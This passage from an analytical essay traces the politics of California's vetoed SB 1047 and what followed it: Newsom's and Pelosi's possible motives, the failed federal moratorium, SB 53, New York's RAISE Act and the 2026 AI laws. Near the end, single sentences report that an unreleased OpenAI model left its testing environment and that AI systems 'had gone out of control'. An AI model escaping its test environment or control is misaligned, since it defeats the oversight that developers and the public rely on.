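Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and he appointed experts to help produce one. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He also said that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that he would have welcomed such criticism while he could still amend the text. This last complaint is strong if the governor's office had not raised its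 criticisms earlier, but only Wiener's side of that exchange is public.

### Lobbyists, donors and tax revenue

Lovely did not think the veto message gave Newsom's real reasons. The summary at the top of Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* calls the veto "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign". The article repeats Lovely's earlier point that the industry doesn't want liability, and adds that insiders can't admit this, so they make other arguments, often against versions of the bill that don't exist.

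There is good evidence of the pressure on Newsom. Jason Kinney, a lobbyist for a16z, was a confidant of the governor, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Politico lists Ron Conway, a wealthy technology investor, among those who fought the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, Conway helped organize the tech industry against the 2021 recall of Newsom and personally gave $200,000 to the campaign against it.

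The claim that pressure led Newsom to veto the bill is an inference. As with the lobbyists, no published record shows what Conway told Newsom about SB 1047, or that Newsom would otherwise have signed it. Donations don't establish his motive either. Conway had also supported Wiener, who wrote the bill anyway. The film industry had also given Newsom money and public support, and he vetoed the bill despite its letter.

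Newsom's record suggests that he may have needed little persuading to veto the bill, and Politico called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year. Lovely observed that Newsom had stood up to fossil fuel and fast food companies but not to big tech. In August, Newsom had arranged for Google and the state to help fund local journalism, in place of proposals to tax tech platforms for it. He had also rejected restrictions on self-driving trucks. Lovely read this as a lack of backbone, but it is equally consistent with Newsom believing that tech companies are good for California.

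Newsom also had the state budget to consider. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the tech industry's booms and busts had recently helped swing the state from a huge surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry that caused the largest of those swings. Protecting tax revenue would be a political motive but hardly a corrupt one, since that revenue pays for public services.

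### Newsom's national ambitions

Another explanation is that Newsom was thinking about running for president and did not want to anger donors. The main person to make this case on the record was Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener. She told Politico that upsetting "a lot of tech donors" would frighten someone who might run in the next four to eight years. After the veto, Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, praised Newsom's leadership.

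This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Stewart was describing the incentives of politicians in general, and Hoffman praised Newsom only after the decision. Newsom's ambition also gave him reasons to sign. Most polls showed majority support for the bill, and a presidential candidate would want help from Hollywood as well as Silicon Valley. In The Verge, Lovely presented the decision as a choice between the state's two most famous industries. That was a fair description of the politics, but it doesn't show how Newsom himself weighed the two.

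### Pelosi's intervention

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, represented San Francisco and was close to Newsom. On 16 August she published a statement that called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li's Fortune article and the letter from eight Democrats. She repeated the criticism on the radio on 29 August, the day after the Assembly vote. Less than an hour after the veto, she praised Newsom for it.

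Lovely wrote in The Guardian that the "death knell probably came from" Pelosi. Her statement against the bill did not stop the Assembly from passing it 12 days later, and nobody has reported a conversation in which she asked Newsom for a veto. Her opposition, her closeness to Newsom and her approval of the veto are all documented, but her influence on his decision remains a reasonable guess.

Two theories about Pelosi's own motives then circulated, one of which concerned money. According to Lovely, her financial disclosure for 2023 showed that her husband's shares and options in four tech companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) were worth somewhere from $16 million to $80 million. Her spokesperson replied that she "does not own any stocks" and had no prior knowledge of, or later involvement in, any transactions. That answers a charge of insider trading better than one of conflict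 of interest, because a politician can know that a spouse owns shares without having any say in the trades. But Lovely's article did not estimate how SB 1047 would have affected the value of those holdings, and it offered no evidence that they influenced her position.

The other theory concerned Pelosi's seat in Congress. People widely expected Wiener to run for it when she retired, perhaps against her daughter Christine, and some suspected that Pelosi opposed the bill to deny Wiener a victory. Lovely reported this as speculation. Politico, which had first published the theory, went further in October, writing that her opposition was "widely seen" as an effort to undercut Wiener. Pelosi had already rejected the theory in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* (2024), saying that Politico did not know what it was talking about and that her opposition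 had "nothing to do with elections".

The expected contest between Wiener and Christine Pelosi never happened. Wiener began campaigning for the House two weeks before Nancy Pelosi announced her retirement in November 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Pelosi's Retirement Throws Open Race for San Francisco Seat*, 2025). Christine Pelosi ran instead for Wiener's state Senate seat (Nightingale, *Nancy Pelosi's daughter to run for Scott Wiener's California state Senate seat*). In the June 2026 House primary, Wiener took 41 percent in preliminary results and Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, took about 29 percent (Rodríguez, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*, 2026).

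Pelosi did try to keep Wiener out of the seat. She endorsed Chan, and C. W. Nevius's *Nancy Pelosi stoops to conquer* described a "full-on assault" in which she criticized Wiener online and lent Chan her veteran communications director. Chan conceded in November, according to Torrez and Seldon's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (2026), and CBS News projected Wiener as the winner in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

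This hostility has a simpler explanation and need not mean that Pelosi was already hostile to Wiener in August 2024. Nevius wrote that Wiener had promised to wait for Pelosi to retire and annoyed her by declaring first. The Hoover Institution also listed the early announcement among Wiener's offences, but noted that until 2025 people had assumed Christine would inherit the seat. So Pelosi could have had her daughter in mind in 2024, even though Christine later ran for a different office.

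She could have opposed the bill without that motive, however. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, who represented other districts, had come out against it the day before with much the same arguments. London Breed, San Francisco's mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener, also opposed it. The succession theory remains speculation, and the 2026 election neither confirms nor refutes it.

### Did Newsom mean what he wrote?

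Mowshowitz looked for anyone who believed the message and found only Ball, who believed at least some of it. Another person had seemed to defend it but was claiming only that Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI more in the future. That narrower claim has held up fairly well, since Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, a year later.

At Dreamforce, Newsom had already expressed two concerns that he repeated in the veto message: he worried about California's competitive position, and he distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. These points may have been mistaken or convenient, but he did not invent them to explain the veto. However, his complaint that the bill covered too few models was absent from the Dreamforce remarks that Lovely and Politico reported, and it is hard to reconcile with his fear of harming open-source developers. Mowshowitz, though scornful, accepted that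 Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill would damage the industry, but did not believe that he wanted a broader one.

Some people thought the veto was right whatever its motive. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren said that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should write them. *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, a conservative commentary in The American Spectator, called for lawmakers to address likely problems such as deepfakes and government surveillance instead of fears from science fiction. Ng argued that if developers released fewer open models, researchers would have less chance to study them and spot problems, which would make AI less safe.

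Like Lofgren, Newsom demanded evidence, but he rejected much of the rest of her argument. He wrote in his veto message that he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's possible threats to national security.

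## After the veto: SB 53, the RAISE Act and the push to override state laws

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that several experts would help California develop safeguards for AI. Their report led to SB 53, a weaker bill that Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, while Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

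In June 2025, Lovely investigated the attempt in Congress to override state AI laws in his reporting for Obsolete. He does not appear to have written an article devoted to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the best sources on those laws are their official texts and other reporters' work.

### The governor's expert group

Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the most advanced models) in September 2024, after the veto, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked SB 1047 in a Fortune article. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks and that outsiders check those disclosures. It also wanted the state to protect whistleblowers and collect reports of safety incidents.

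Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says these recommendations mostly mirror the policies Newsom had vetoed, except that the group did not seriously discuss legal liability. That is a large exception, because SB 1047 would have used liability to make companies take care.

Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report came out, he added rules on safety plans and incidents. His office said the bill would turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law.

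### The proposed ten-year moratorium

Meanwhile, Congress was considering overriding state AI laws with federal law, which is called federal preemption. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a provision that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* covered the provision's progress through the Senate.

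Lovely overstated the case in writing that Congress had never really overridden state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. The 1994 trucking law, which Lovely gives as an example of the usual approach, mainly stopped states from regulating truckers' prices, routes and services. A 1998 law also barred new state taxes on internet access. But the AI provision was unusually broad. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the provision would probably have overridden.

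The moratorium was in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Everything in them must affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. Under the bill as it stood in late June, a state that took any of this money would have had to comply with the moratorium or risk losing its whole share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband fund.

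Lovely pointed out that this put the most pressure on poorer, rural states, many of them Republican. Montana's share of the broadband fund equaled 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's equaled 0.3 percent. California and New York, the states whose AI laws worried the industry most, could have turned down the new money fairly easily and kept their laws.

### Who pushed it, and what Lovely's sources expected

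Lovely's sources disagreed about where the provision came from. A political consultant advising its opponents said it began as a coordinated effort by tech companies that faced bills in several states and wanted to make other legislatures hesitate. A tech lobbyist called it a "fluke" that came from a16z, and said larger companies wanted the same thing but feared looking greedy. Both spoke anonymously. Lovely's main named source, Jason Van Beek, worked for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit lobbying against the moratorium.

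OpenAI, Meta, Google and a16z all asked the White House, in written submissions, for federal law to override state AI laws in some form. The trade group TechNet proposed a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention overriding state laws in their submissions, though the Financial Times later reported that a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive publicly called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument."

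Lovely wrote that SB 1047 was "likely a major inspiration" for the moratorium. The timing fits, since Lovely traced the idea to a May 2024 blog post, and California's Senate first passed the bill that month. But none of the people quoted made that connection, and by 2025 companies had many other state bills to worry about. OpenAI (2025) put the number at about 1,000 in a public explanation of its position on state rules.

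Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies faced a "patchwork" of conflicting laws. Lovely asked for an example of two state AI laws with incompatible requirements. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, but gave no example of a contradiction. Lovely was right that inconsistent laws do not necessarily contradict each other, but they can still be expensive to follow, and cost was a large part of the industry's complaint.

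Several insiders had expected the provision to fail on procedural grounds. Van Beek was "shocked" when the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, let it through. Even if every Democrat voted to remove it, its opponents then needed four Republican votes. They also feared the majority leader would put it back in a final amendment.

The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Cruz had just cut it to five years in a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, but she abandoned the deal. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to fail.

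The consultant also predicted that the moratorium would make it harder for national Democrats to oppose state AI bills, as Pelosi had in 2024. The consultant said New York's two senators had taken no position on the RAISE Act, even privately. The moratorium is a plausible reason for their silence, but this explanation comes from someone working for its opponents.

### How SB 53 compares with SB 1047

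Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. The table compares SB 53 as signed with the bill Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
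| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Liability | Damages for failing to take reasonable care | No new liability |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow; must amount to reasonable care | Publish and follow; no such standard |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
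| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Penalties | 10 to 30 percent of computing cost, only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |

SB 53 also has no shutdown requirement and does not bar the release of a dangerous model.

Newsom's best-known objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a limit legislators had raised from $100 million in late August. His objection therefore applies at least as strongly to the law he signed. He may have thought narrow coverage mattered less when the duties were light, but it is hard to believe that coverage alone decided the veto.

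SB 53 also gave Anthropic several things it had asked for in SB 1047 but didn't get. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, the whistleblower section leaves out contractors, and large cloud-computing customers face no identity checks. But SB 53 is weaker on liability than what Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, had been willing to accept. In 2024 Anthropic proposed that developers should be liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

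### Enforcement without audits

Suppose a large developer promises to test a model for hacking ability, then skips the tests to meet a launch date, and criminals use the model to cause $600 million in damage. The state could have sought damages close to that amount under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it can seek at most $1 million per violation. The victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, and Transformer noted that published safety plans might help a jury decide what counts as reasonable care.

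If the skipped tests had led to no harm or imminent danger, SB 53 would be the stricter law, because it allows a fine for breaking the promise itself, while SB 1047 would have allowed only a court order. SB 53 thus restored some of the pre-harm enforcement that SB 1047 had lost in August 2024.

But the state first has to find out that the developer skipped the tests. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in late August 2025. According to Transformer, catching a company would now depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Incident reports help less, because a developer that never ran a test may not know it has anything to report.

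Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying. The loss of the audits fits that account, but the lack of liability provisions fits it less well, because the governor's experts had already left liability out of their recommendations.

### How the companies' positions changed

The industry fought SB 53 more quietly than SB 1047. In July 2025 Wiener wrote to companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI, asking for their views. Most stayed neutral, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025), and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Transformer reported that opponents now complained, mostly in private meetings at Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

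OpenAI wanted a way around the state's rules. In an August letter to Newsom, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Sparing companies duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim, but the European code did not require them to publish their safety plans in full, which was a central purpose of SB 53.

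Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and had since worked on AI policy in the White House, told Transformer that SB 53 would not settle most people's worries about AI but could still be "worth doing." He put the chance of Newsom signing it at about 75 percent.

OpenAI's position later shifted much further. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked for stronger cybersecurity rules and monitoring of models during training. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had left its testing environment the month before.

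### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate.

Obsolete described the bill as using liability law to enforce safety testing. That is a loose description. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* called it primarily a transparency bill, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It was still stronger than SB 53 in three ways:

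- It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, even if they had no revenue. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, as a likely example.
- A developer's safety plan had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if carried out.
- A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

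The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by a16z, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York that year. It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act alone appeared more than six million times. Bores said he had sent an early draft to the leading AI companies and received substantive comments from some of them. He said California venture capital groups chose not to suggest changes and then spent heavily to kill the bill.

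New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with SB 53's, nearly word for word, Lapowsky reported for Transformer in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Axios confirmed the proposal with its own sources in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

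Hochul signed the act on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it substantially. The amendments brought it close to California's law, dropped the ban on release, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo, which gives developers 72 hours to report after determining that a critical safety incident occurred. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy."

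### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores was by then running for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers included a16z and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, named him as its first target. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, The Nation's preview of the June 2026 primary, Nichols (2026) called the contest over AI "brutal (and super-expensive)."

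Bores lost the crowded Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). The spending may have hurt Bores, but it also brought him national attention, and the result alone doesn't show how many votes the spending changed. Other legislators may still take his loss as a warning, which would help the industry whether or not the money decided the race.

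### Preemption after the Senate vote

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but gave up. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to override them.

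States continued to act. In 2026, Newsom issued an order on companies that sell AI to the state. The American Bazaar reported that California would itself assess any company the federal government labelled a supply chain risk, as it had labelled Anthropic. In July, Illinois passed a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California had dropped this requirement from SB 53.

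Many people on both sides of the argument still wanted national rules. In September 2026 Newsom called on the federal government to adopt them, and OpenAI urged Congress to make safety requirements mandatory.

### Did California restore audits or liability in 2026?

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI audits. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organizations that assess AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both bills and that the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed them.

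Neither law requires developers to be audited. SB 813's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, called its framework "voluntary" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. In a letter on the bill, BSA welcomed amendments from 24 August that made explicit that the framework is voluntary. California will have approved auditors, but developers can decline to hire them.

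SB 813 does not restore liability either, and early versions would have reduced it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes civil immunity for harm caused by AI that an approved private body had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's successive versions, includes a draft under which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that protection. AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025, was the closest California came to expanding liability. It stops defendants from escaping a lawsuit by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but it creates no new duty to prevent catastrophes.

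On 18 September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems that had gone out of control, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047, including the "kill switch" that opponents had attacked in 2024. The order did not yet require a kill switch. Experts would consider one alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Newsom had also appointed experts in an earlier dispute over AI safety, but this time they were to study two of the requirements he had vetoed.

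He signed more AI bills on 30 September. The governor's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes rules on firing workers, medical decisions, deepfakes and companies that make genetic material to order. The last of these addresses a catastrophic risk by requiring the companies to check their customers and what they send out. None of the measures the announcement describes requires audits of frontier developers or makes them liable for catastrophes.

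### Lovely's book and its reception

Lovely's *Obsolete* came out the same month. Its aim, to stop companies from building machines that replace human labour, goes well beyond any of these laws. Even SB 1047 would have let a developer automate every job if it took reasonable care to prevent disasters. California's new employment rules come closer to the book's subject by requiring employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, but they apply to employers rather than the companies building the technology.

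Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* reviewed the book as a work of political economy that looks at AI from above rather than through the eyes of individual workers. On regulation, the review's introductory summary says that managing AI's risks "will mean taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry." Lovely had made much the same argument in Jacobin in 2024.

The reviewer highlighted the alliances in the fight over SB 1047, described early in the book, with Elon Musk and the Service Employees International Union on one side and Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen on the other. Lovely's claim that a tiny, well-funded group is trying to make people obsolete might sound "tendentious at best", the reviewer wrote, but AI companies have been remarkably open about wanting to do away with human labour. Their openness is good evidence of their intentions, but it doesn't show whether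 they will succeed.
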